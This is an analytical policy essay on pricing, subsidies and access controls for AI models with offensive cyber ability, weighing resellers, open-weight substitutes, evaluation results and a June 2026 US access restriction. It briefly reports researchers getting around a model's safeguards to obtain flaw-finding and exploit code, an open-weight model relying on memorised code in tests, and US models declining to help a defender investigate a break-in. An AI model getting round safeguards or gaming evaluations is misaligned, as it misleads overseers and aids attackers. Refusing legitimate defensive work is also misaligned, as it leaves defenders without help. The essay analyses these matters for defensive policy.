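AI companies can make resold access more expensive without charging honest customers more. Suppose a reseller pays $10 for an account that comes with $100 of credit. It must charge at least $10 for that credit to avoid losing money, so the largest discount it can offer is 90%. If better checks at sign-up raise the reseller's cost to $50 per account, the largest discount falls to 50%, while the list price stays the same.

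Okta recommends requiring a passkey at sign-up. A passkey replaces the password with a secret stored on a device, such as a phone or a plug-in security key. Okta has not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, and argues that they would make mass registration uneconomic. But Okta sells passkey technology, and fraudsters may have had no reason to deal with passkeys while so many services accept passwords.

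Passkeys do less to protect an account once its owner has signed in. Malware can copy the small file that keeps a user logged in, and whoever has the copy may not need to sign in. Okta examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found 561 Anthropic login files on 404 of them. Of those files, 164 had not expired. It also found 24 working keys for four other AI services, including OpenAI and Google Gemini. A newer technique ties a login to one device, so a copy is useless elsewhere. Chrome has supported it on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to add support too.

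API keys need spending ceilings. With a ceiling of $500, a thief who resells at 80% off can make at most $100 from a key, whatever the list price is. Raising the price then leaves the thief with fewer tokens to sell and no extra money, so it no longer makes stealing a key more profitable. The ceiling also limits the owner's loss to $500. A customer in OpenAI's top standard tier who hasn't set a lower ceiling could lose up to $200,000 in a month.

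Spending limits work only if the thief cannot change them. Unit 42 has found that intruders with a privileged account can remove billing limits and turn off alerts, so it advises companies to review who can do this. Companies could also require a second person to approve any increase. That would slow down a defender who needs more tokens during an attack, so a company should decide in advance who can approve an increase at night.

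Companies could also replace permanent keys with ones that soon expire. At the top speed in OpenAI's highest standard tier, a thief could use $400 of GPT-6 Astra a minute, so a key that expired after 15 minutes would limit the loss to $6,000. This would not prevent all theft, because Unit 42 has seen resellers use stolen credentials within minutes. Restricting a key to the company's own network addresses would help more, since the thief could not use it from anywhere else.

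Such precautions are most worthwhile for verified defenders, whose accounts can unlock models that thieves can't easily get elsewhere. The precautions are also cheap compared with the credits. If a pair of hardware keys costs $100 (an assumed price), giving a pair to each of the 75 users that Anthropic allows by default in its Red Team tier would cost $7,500, or 1.5% of an equal share of OpenAI's programme ($500,000). Anthropic already requires Red Team users to work on devices their organisation controls, which should make it harder for malware to steal their logins.

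Companies could make credits harder to resell. If OpenAI released $500,000 in six monthly instalments, a thief who got in during the first month could take about $83,000 instead of the whole amount. A company could also give credits that work only for code scans, such as those in Claude Security. Few buyers of resold access would want these credits, because most want a model they can use for their own work.

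## Can attackers simply pay, or switch to models anyone can download?

An attacker without a stolen account or a reseller can still pay the list price or download a model and run it. Well-funded groups can easily afford that price, and downloadable models limit how much a seller can charge anyone else.

### What attacks earn

Governments buy zero-days, which are exploits for flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for zero-days that break into iPhones and up to $3 million for ones that break into the Chrome browser. Suppose a model builds a saleable Chrome exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt uses $500 of tokens (both figures are invented). Each exploit would then cost $500,000 on average, so token prices would have to rise sixfold to eliminate the profit from a $3 million sale.

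Ransoms are smaller but more common. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for their victims, put the median payment at about $111,000 in the last quarter of 2024, when one in four of the victims it handled paid. If a gang breaks into one target in ten and spends $100 on tokens for each target (these figures are again invented), it would earn an average of about $2,800 per target. Doubling the token price would reduce its earnings after token costs by about 4%.

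In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). If the thieves had spent $1 million on AI model tokens, a hundredfold price rise would have brought their bill to $100 million, less than 2% of what they took.

People disagree about how much AI mattered in that theft. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool belonged to Binance, that it was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, no token price would have affected the thieves, because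 Binance was paying for the AI they used. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) adds that cryptocurrency companies have been hacked so often that another hack is weak evidence of new harm from AI.

### Which attackers a price could move

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe groups attackers by what they want: money from individuals, money from organisations, or an advantage over another country. These aims correspond roughly to opportunists, organised crime and states.

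| Attacker | Typical aim | Likely response to a higher token price |
|---|---|---|
| State | Spying, sabotage and, for North Korea, money | Pays it, or runs its own model |
| Organised crime | Ransoms and large thefts | Drops the poorest targets, or switches to a cheaper model |
| Opportunist | Scams and easy break-ins | Uses less AI, and may return to older methods |

A state can pay any price that an ordinary business can pay. Saxe argues that the main deterrent to using a commercial model was the risk of exposure. Even an attacker who opened a fake account and tricked the model into helping left a record of targets and methods that the seller could later find. He thinks GLM-5.2 removed that risk in June 2026, because a group can run it privately on eight H200s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that is $384 a day. The risk of exposure didn't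 deter everyone, though, since Anthropic has caught many people using Claude for crime. It probably mattered most to spies, who have more to lose than an account if they are discovered.

A price rise can change which victims a criminal gang chooses. In the ransom example, the gang earns an average of 2.5% of the ransom per target, so if it spends $100 on tokens for each target, it breaks even on ransoms of $4,000. Doubling the token price raises that to $8,000. A few very small firms would become unprofitable to attack, but a hospital that might pay $500,000 would be in as much danger as before.

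Opportunists have the least money, so they should respond most to prices. But many of them don't need an advanced model. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, observes that they want easy money and can still get it from flaws that are years old. As of September, he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. He expects these attackers to avoid extra work unless forced, and to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job. A price that keeps them away from AI would therefore prevent only the additional harm that AI makes possible, since they would keep exploiting the old flaws.

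### What attackers pay for besides tokens

Building an exploit used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, given 18 recent Firefox patches, built eight working exploits on its own. An attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and resources. To use a browser exploit, for example, an attacker has to set up a website and get people to visit it.

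Attackers can still lose the money after a victim pays them. Colonial Pipeline, the US fuel network, paid its attackers 75 bitcoin in 2021, worth about $4.4 million at the time. Within weeks, the US Justice Department seized 63.7 of them, or 85%. No plausible price for AI tokens would have taken as large a share of the attackers' income.

Laundering also costs far more than tokens. If a launderer's fee on a $111,000 ransom rises from 20% to 30% (invented rates), the gang loses $11,100, enough to buy tokens for 111 targets at $100 each. The risk of arrest is a similar cost. For a criminal who would pay $1 million to stay out of prison and faces a 1% chance of going there for each attack, the expected cost is $10,000 per attack.

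In the break-even formula, all of this is part of K, the costs other than tokens. Seizures and arrests raise K only for attackers, because defenders don't launder money or risk prison, whereas a higher token price affects defenders too.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest were for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. AISI also ran each model ten times on its simulated network attack.

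The open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The gap was wider on the long attack. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best at security even when it was new. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan.

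AISI also estimated what a run of 100 million tokens would cost at each developer's advertised prices.

| Model | Cost of one run | Finished the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | About $85 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | No |

None of the priced models finished, so these are the costs of failed attempts. Nobody appears to have published the cost of a successful attempt.

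An open-weight model finished the attack within a week of AISI's report. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, it never ran its own commands on the target, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average.

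Zhipu's GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap. Zhipu announced the model in August but delayed releasing its files by two weeks to test its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's were available to anyone. On the same set of Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, Crosley reports. Fasano and his colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far.

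Results on long attacks were again weaker. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once in tests by the testing company Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too. Remembered code would not help an attacker facing a bank's private code, so tests on public code may overstate the danger to private systems.

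Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on what they measure. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a security index from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability and counted the days between the release of an open-weight model's files and the release of the first closed model with an equal score.

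| Estimate | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short security tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Security benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Security index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release |

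The lag in hacking ability is probably longer than 64 days. Moonshot said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But people who download a model can generally remove its safeguards.

### A ceiling on what attackers will pay

An attacker who can do the same job with a downloaded model will not pay much more for a commercial one. The attacker will compare the models by cost per success, which can differ greatly from cost per token. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. If it had made 400 attempts at $10 each (invented figures), each exploit would have cost $2,000. A model with tokens ten times as expensive would have cost less per exploit if it had succeeded one time in ten.

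Let c be the token cost of one attempt with the open-weight model and K the other costs of an attempt. The open-weight model succeeds with probability q₀ and the restricted model with probability q₁. A success costs (c + K)/q₀ with the open-weight model and (P + K)/q₁ with the restricted one, where P is what the seller charges for the tokens in one attempt. Setting these equal gives the highest P an attacker would accept before switching:

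P = (q₁/q₀)(c + K) − K

AISI's network attack provides rough numbers for an estimate. The estimate assumes that the restricted model succeeds in seven of ten attempts, like the best model AISI tested, and costs $140 per attempt. That figure is the cost of an Opus 4.6 run multiplied by about 1.6 to reflect Mythos 5.2's higher token prices. The estimate also assumes that the open-weight model succeeds in one of ten attempts, like Kimi K3, and costs $50 per attempt, close to the figure for GLM-5.2. With no other costs, a success costs $200 on average with the restricted model and $500 with the open-weight one, although each open-weight attempt is 64% cheaper.

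The seller could raise the price to $350 per attempt before this attacker switched to the open-weight model. The next table shows how this maximum price changes with the model's quality and the other costs.

| Open-weight success rate | Other costs per attempt | Cost per success, open-weight | Most the seller can charge per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0 | $500 | $350 |
| 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $10,500 | $6,350 |
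| 6 in 10 | $0 | $83 | $58 |
| 6 in 10 | $1,000 | $1,750 | $225 |
| 7 in 10 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $50 |

When failures are expensive, a better model is worth much more, so the ceiling in the second row is high. But it falls quickly as the open-weight model improves. Once the two models are equally good, the attacker won't pay more than $50, whatever the other costs are.

The third column matters more for safety. An attack worth more than the amount in that column is profitable whatever the restricted model costs, because the attacker can use the open-weight one. In the first row that amount is $500, so no price on the restricted model can stop an attack worth more than that. Raising the price from $140 to $350 would take more money from attackers, but defenders would also pay 2.5 times as much for each run.

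For easier tasks, current prices are already above the ceiling, so an attacker who cares only about cost would have switched without any price rise. AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On the tasks Opus 4.5 shared with DeepSeek V4-Pro, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

Lee (2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert quotes Epoch's description of one exploit that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a certain website. Whatever Anthropic and OpenAI charge, an attacker can get this kind of exploit for about $1,000 in computing.

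### How long a better model keeps its advantage

A price can deter attackers to some extent while the restricted model can do things that no substitute can. Mythos Preview was in that position in April 2026. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that, with occasional hints, Mythos took over the target on 21 of 41 Chrome flaws. GPT-5.5 did so on two, and no other model in the test succeeded on any. An attacker who needed such an exploit and couldn't write one would have had no comparable model to use instead.

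Zhipu released GLM-5.3's files less than five months later. Mythos Preview had 56 successes to GLM-5.3's 50, so it was then worth only about 12% more per attempt, ignoring other costs. Its original token prices were five times those of Opus 4.6, so the extra cost per attempt was almost certainly far more than 12%. Newer restricted models have since moved ahead again, so a seller could in principle charge a high price for each new model and lower it as open-weight models catch up. But defenders would then face the high price in the months when they most need the model to find flaws before attackers do.

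Some attackers seem to use openly available AI. Axios reported in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, and the UK's cybersecurity agency named cheap open models as one reason for the rise in attacks since September. That rise began just after the release of GLM-5.3's files, but the timing is weak evidence that the model contributed, because the agency also blamed resellers.

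Lambert is less worried about open-weight models. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that it had changed much, and he argued that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. By 30 October, after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, he still largely held this view but admitted he was nervous. If he is right that one exploit is only a small part of an attack, open-weight models add less to ΔA than their test scores suggest. Commercial models would then add less too, which would weaken the case for a deterrent price.

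Defenders can also switch to models anyone can download. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after US models declined to help. A small hospital would find it harder to run a large model on rented chips, so a high price for commercial models could still leave it without an AI model to use.

### Why long attacks may be different

On AISI's simulated network, a weaker model can make up for failures by trying again. Crosley calculates that a model with a one-in-ten chance of success has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. At $50 each, those attempts cost $500. But AISI's network has no defenders, and an attacker on a real network may lose access after a failed attempt.

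Suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance (an invented rate) of alerting the defenders, who then lock the attacker out for good. A model that succeeds on 70% of attempts gets through before being locked out 82% of the time, while one that succeeds on 10% gets through only 18% of the time. An attacker who has been locked out can't use cheap tokens to try again, so a better model is hard to replace against a well-monitored network, and attackers would pay a high price for it.

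Many networks are not monitored that well. Crosley reports that when AISI let a model attack a copy of its own research platform, a basic commercial alerting system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the activity as abnormal. A patient attacker with a $50 model would get many more attempts against an organisation that had only the basic system.

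## Will companies keep such prices, and what can governments add?

Credits and defender discounts last only as long as companies choose to offer them. OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money and competing on price. Governments can pay for some of the help for defenders, or make it harder for companies to withdraw it.

### Competition pushes prices down

On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that family, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20% and left the price of Sol, the strongest, unchanged. The example review from the first section would have cost $92 on Luna before the cut and $18.40 after it.

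OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to greater efficiency. Under human direction, Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the models, which helped reduce the cost of serving it by 20%. But a company can also keep such savings as profit. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* notes that these cuts came three weeks after launch, while price cuts often come months after. It adds that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that customers had come to care much more about price.

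Competition like this makes a deterrent price hard to sustain. In an invented example, two companies each sell $100 million of similar AI use a month and spend half of that on computing. One doubles its price to discourage attackers, and three-quarters of its customers move to its rival. Its monthly profit falls from $50 million to $37.5 million, while the rival's rises to $87.5 million. The attackers who moved are still attacking, and the first company earns nothing from any attacks its price prevented. The two companies could avoid this by agreeing to raise prices together, but that would probably break competition law.

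Charging a high price only for the restricted models would not do much either, because general models have much of the same ability. Anthropic tested how many publicly known flaws its models could rediscover. Opus 5.5, a general model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, compared with 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1 and 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Safeguards keep ordinary Opus customers from using this ability. To deter attackers by price instead, Anthropic would have to charge more for a model that people also use for ordinary programming and office work.

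### What $1 billion in credits costs

A credit costs the seller less than its face value because the list price includes a margin. In October 2025, OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue from paying users after paying for the computing that served them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins*. At that margin, $1 of use costs OpenAI about 30 cents. Other estimates of the cost are higher. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion on sales of about $13 billion, or about 58 cents per dollar. Epoch AI compares $4 billion in running costs with $6 billion in revenue, or about 67 cents per dollar.

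| Estimate | Cost of serving $1 of use | Cost of $1 billion in credits, if recipients use them all |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | $0.30 | $300 million |
| TechSpot | $0.58 | $580 million |
| Epoch AI | $0.67 | $670 million |

The cost of additional use can be very different from these averages. When chips would otherwise stand idle, extra use costs little more than electricity. When computing is scarce, credits take capacity away from paying customers, and the seller loses the full price of those sales. Anthropic seems to have been short of computing in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity.

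A rough formula for the seller's cost is:

F × u × (s + r(1 − s))

F is the face value of the credits, u is the share that recipients use, and s is the cost of serving that use as a share of the list price. The share of the use that replaces a sale is r, which counts both use the recipient would have paid for and use that left a paying customer without service. Suppose recipients use 60% of OpenAI's $1 billion in credits, serving costs 30% of the list price, and a tenth of the use replaces sales. The credits then cost OpenAI $222 million, not counting staff who train the recipients. If all of the use replaces sales, they cost $600 million.

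The seller can also earn this money back. If recipients later buy $317 million of use at list price, a 70% margin on those sales would cover the $222 million. Recipients have a reason to stay, because switching suppliers means retraining staff and rebuilding whatever they've connected to the model. On the day OpenAI announced the $1 billion, its partners announced more than 35 commercial products and services that use its Daybreak models.

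OpenAI may not lose money on its half-price offer to governments. If it charges 50 cents for use normally priced at $1 and spends 30 cents on computing, it makes 20 cents. On TechSpot's figures, however, it would lose 8 cents.

### Does the motive matter?

A patch protects a water utility just as well if the company that paid for it did so to win customers. The prospect of sales may even keep a programme going longer than goodwill would.

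But the motive can affect who gets help. A company looking for sales has more to gain from a growing regional bank than from a volunteer who maintains a free library, even if the volunteer's fixes protect far more people. OpenAI's programme is open to both, but OpenAI hasn't said how it divides the money.

A company's finances can also affect when the help ends. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion and returned to an operating loss. If the credits cost OpenAI $222 million over six months, that is about 1% of its losses at the third-quarter rate, so cancelling them would save little. But nothing obliges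 OpenAI to offer more when the six months end in March 2027. The government discount is more secure because the agreement runs until the end of 2028.

### Why defenders buy too little

Fixing a flaw in a widely used program also protects people who paid nothing toward finding it. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. A defender who ignores the benefit to others will stop searching for flaws too early.

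The evidence on token budgets gives a rough idea of how much too early. In AISI and Irregular's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by a roughly fixed number of percentage points. Call that increase g. Let L be the total loss that flaws in a program could cause, and x the amount spent on searching. If real searches follow the same pattern and the owner fixes what they find, one more dollar of searching prevents a loss of:

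gL / (x ln 2)

Searching is worthwhile for society until the benefit of another dollar spent falls to $1, which happens when x = gL / ln 2. An owner who bears only a share θ of the loss counts that share of the benefit, and so spends θ times as much.

Suppose L is $10 million and each doubling of spending adds five percentage points. The best amount to spend is then about $721,000, but an owner who bears a quarter of the loss spends only about $180,000. A discount of 1 − θ, here 75%, raises total spending to the best amount. The owner still pays $180,000, and the sponsor covers the other $541,000.

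A bank that bears nearly all of its own losses needs almost no subsidy. A volunteer who loses nothing has a θ of zero, so the tokens would have to be free, and the subsidy should also cover the volunteer's time.

The externality is also a problem for the R Street Institute, a think tank that wants the market to decide who gets advanced models. In its example, a bank has the advantage over an attacker with the same model because the bank can scan its own source code. That is a good argument for selling to banks, but in a market, those who can pay the most get the most use, and many people who maintain shared software have no budget.

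### Who should pay?

Software makers are the first choice for their own products because they earn money from the code and can fix it. If the law made them liable for losses from flaws they could reasonably have found, θ would rise toward 1 and they would need less subsidy. But liability could lead volunteers to stop publishing free software.

Insurers gain when their customers have fewer break-ins, but they share the benefit of a software fix with competitors. Suppose fixing a shared library costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of insured losses. An insurer with a tenth of the market saves only $500,000, so it won't fund the fix by itself. It has a better reason to pay for a second login check at a company it insures, because it keeps the savings.

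AI companies can supply tokens more cheaply than anyone else, because they pay the serving cost instead of the list price. Making them contribute is also arguably fair, since they sell an ability that attackers use too. A levy on their sales would raise money from OpenAI and Anthropic but little from a developer that gives its models away.

Governments should pay for security work that no company has enough reason to fund, including security for volunteers' code and small utilities. They should also pay to secure the software their agencies build for themselves. IAPS points out that Glasswing does not cover this software and that only the government can secure it. If AI companies supply cheap tokens, governments can spend public money on engineers.

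### What governments can do

| Measure | Effect on defenders | Effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Fund defensive work | Large, if it pays for repairs | Makes flaws harder to find |
| Negotiate discounts | Cheaper use for eligible organisations | Little direct effect |
| Share threat information | Help goes first to systems in most danger | Protects their likely targets |
| Verify defenders | Faster approval for small organisations | Makes it harder to pose as a defender |
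| Require checks on customers | Paperwork, delays and some wrongful refusals | Makes fake accounts more expensive |
| Restrict a model | They lose the model | They lose it too, but may have substitutes |

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* mostly recommends supportive measures. It proposes that the US government expand programmes such as the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the military research agency DARPA to build automated security tools. It also recommends grants and training for local governments and infrastructure operators, incentives for developers that support important defenders, and technical guidance on controlling access.

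The government could also bargain for better prices on behalf of many defenders at once. IAPS suggests that the White House negotiate agreements for federal agencies, their contractors and other important organisations, covering current and future models, including cheaper ones. The September deal with OpenAI does part of this but leaves out privately owned hospitals and power companies.

Governments can provide threat information that AI companies cannot easily get for themselves. Companies can see how people use their own models, but they have no general access to classified intelligence about which systems foreign hackers are targeting. IAPS proposes that a task force including the intelligence agencies decide where access would help most. If the agencies learned that hackers were targeting one make of water pump controller, OpenAI could offer credits and engineers first to the utilities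 that use it. The agencies could share a list of priorities without revealing how they got the information.

Governments are also well placed to confirm who is a defender, because they already license banks and keep records of public water systems. Their confirmation would spare a small utility some paperwork, but it would not show whether the utility could keep its account safe.

### The restriction of June 2026

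The US government tried the most severe option in June. On 2 June the president issued an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation with AI companies on releasing new models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, a week later. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model.

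Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but an outside expert who read Amazon's findings also described the prompts as defensive work. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) identifies her as Katie Moussouris, the head of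 Luta Security.

Security leaders protested within two days. Their open letter had 54 signatures at first, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026), and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories argued that the government was taking the best tools from defenders while their adversaries advanced. Zack Korman of the security startup Embroidery, a critic quoted by SC Media, noted that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. His point about Mythos is fair, but Fable had been on sale to everyone.

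Quartz (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, down from about 200 organisations before the order. Most defenders who wanted to switch to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, couldn't. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to a government request to release it first to a small group of approved partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks.

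The restriction probably did more harm than good, judged by ΔD and ΔA, although nobody has measured either. Defenders lost the models for two to three weeks, while attackers lost little because they could get the same results as the reported technique from a model anyone can download. The best argument for the order is that officials could not be sure at first how much the technique unlocked. If it had unlocked everything Mythos could do, a short suspension would have been a reasonable precaution. But officials could have checked this with Anthropic before cutting off hospitals and banks.

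Some of the order's harmful effects continued after it ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Security experts told Axios they feared companies would go further and remove defensive abilities from their models to avoid punishment. That does not seem to have happened, since OpenAI launched Daybreak Red in August and Anthropic widened its verification programme in October.

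### Laws on price, subsidy and use

No law or bill appears to set token prices for dual-use models, require discounts for defenders or cap usage. The June order controlled who could have access and did not mention price. Its legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

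A government could solve the undercutting problem by taxing tokens, since every seller it taxed would have to pay. But a tax would have the same flaw as any price rise for everyone, and attackers could avoid it by running an open-weight model. A tax credit for software makers that repair shared code would be better targeted and, unlike a company's credits, would continue if the company changed its plans.

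### Defenders outside the United States

Foreign defenders can rely on access less than American ones can. The June order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those from allied countries. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to the first group of US organisations, its international partners had to wait. Glasswing's expansion earlier that month had added organisations from more than fifteen countries. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to get access in June, according to the security vendor Aviatrix.

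The order also affected foreigners working for American companies. A US bank with a Canadian on its security team would have had to stop that person from using the model. The exemption of 26 June covered foreign employees of the approved organisations, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users. Nationality is a poor guide to intent, since both attackers and defenders can be American or foreign.

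Subsidies also favour Americans. OpenAI's government discount is only for US bodies. In September the company said only that it intended to extend its $1 billion programme to partner countries in the coming weeks. A hospital in Kenya may therefore have to pay full price for protection against attackers who can download the same models as anyone else.

Foreign governments can negotiate their own discounts, and small countries could do so as a group. They can also look for other suppliers. R Street Institute cites the Japanese company Sakana AI, which says its Fugu system, designed to work around export controls, matches Fable and Mythos. An open-weight model is another safeguard, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that a hospital already has.

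The United States has its own reasons to help programmers abroad. A programmer in Germany or India may maintain a library that American hospitals use, and a fix written there protects those hospitals as well as one written in California. A subsidy limited to American programmers would miss some of the cheapest ways to protect Americans.
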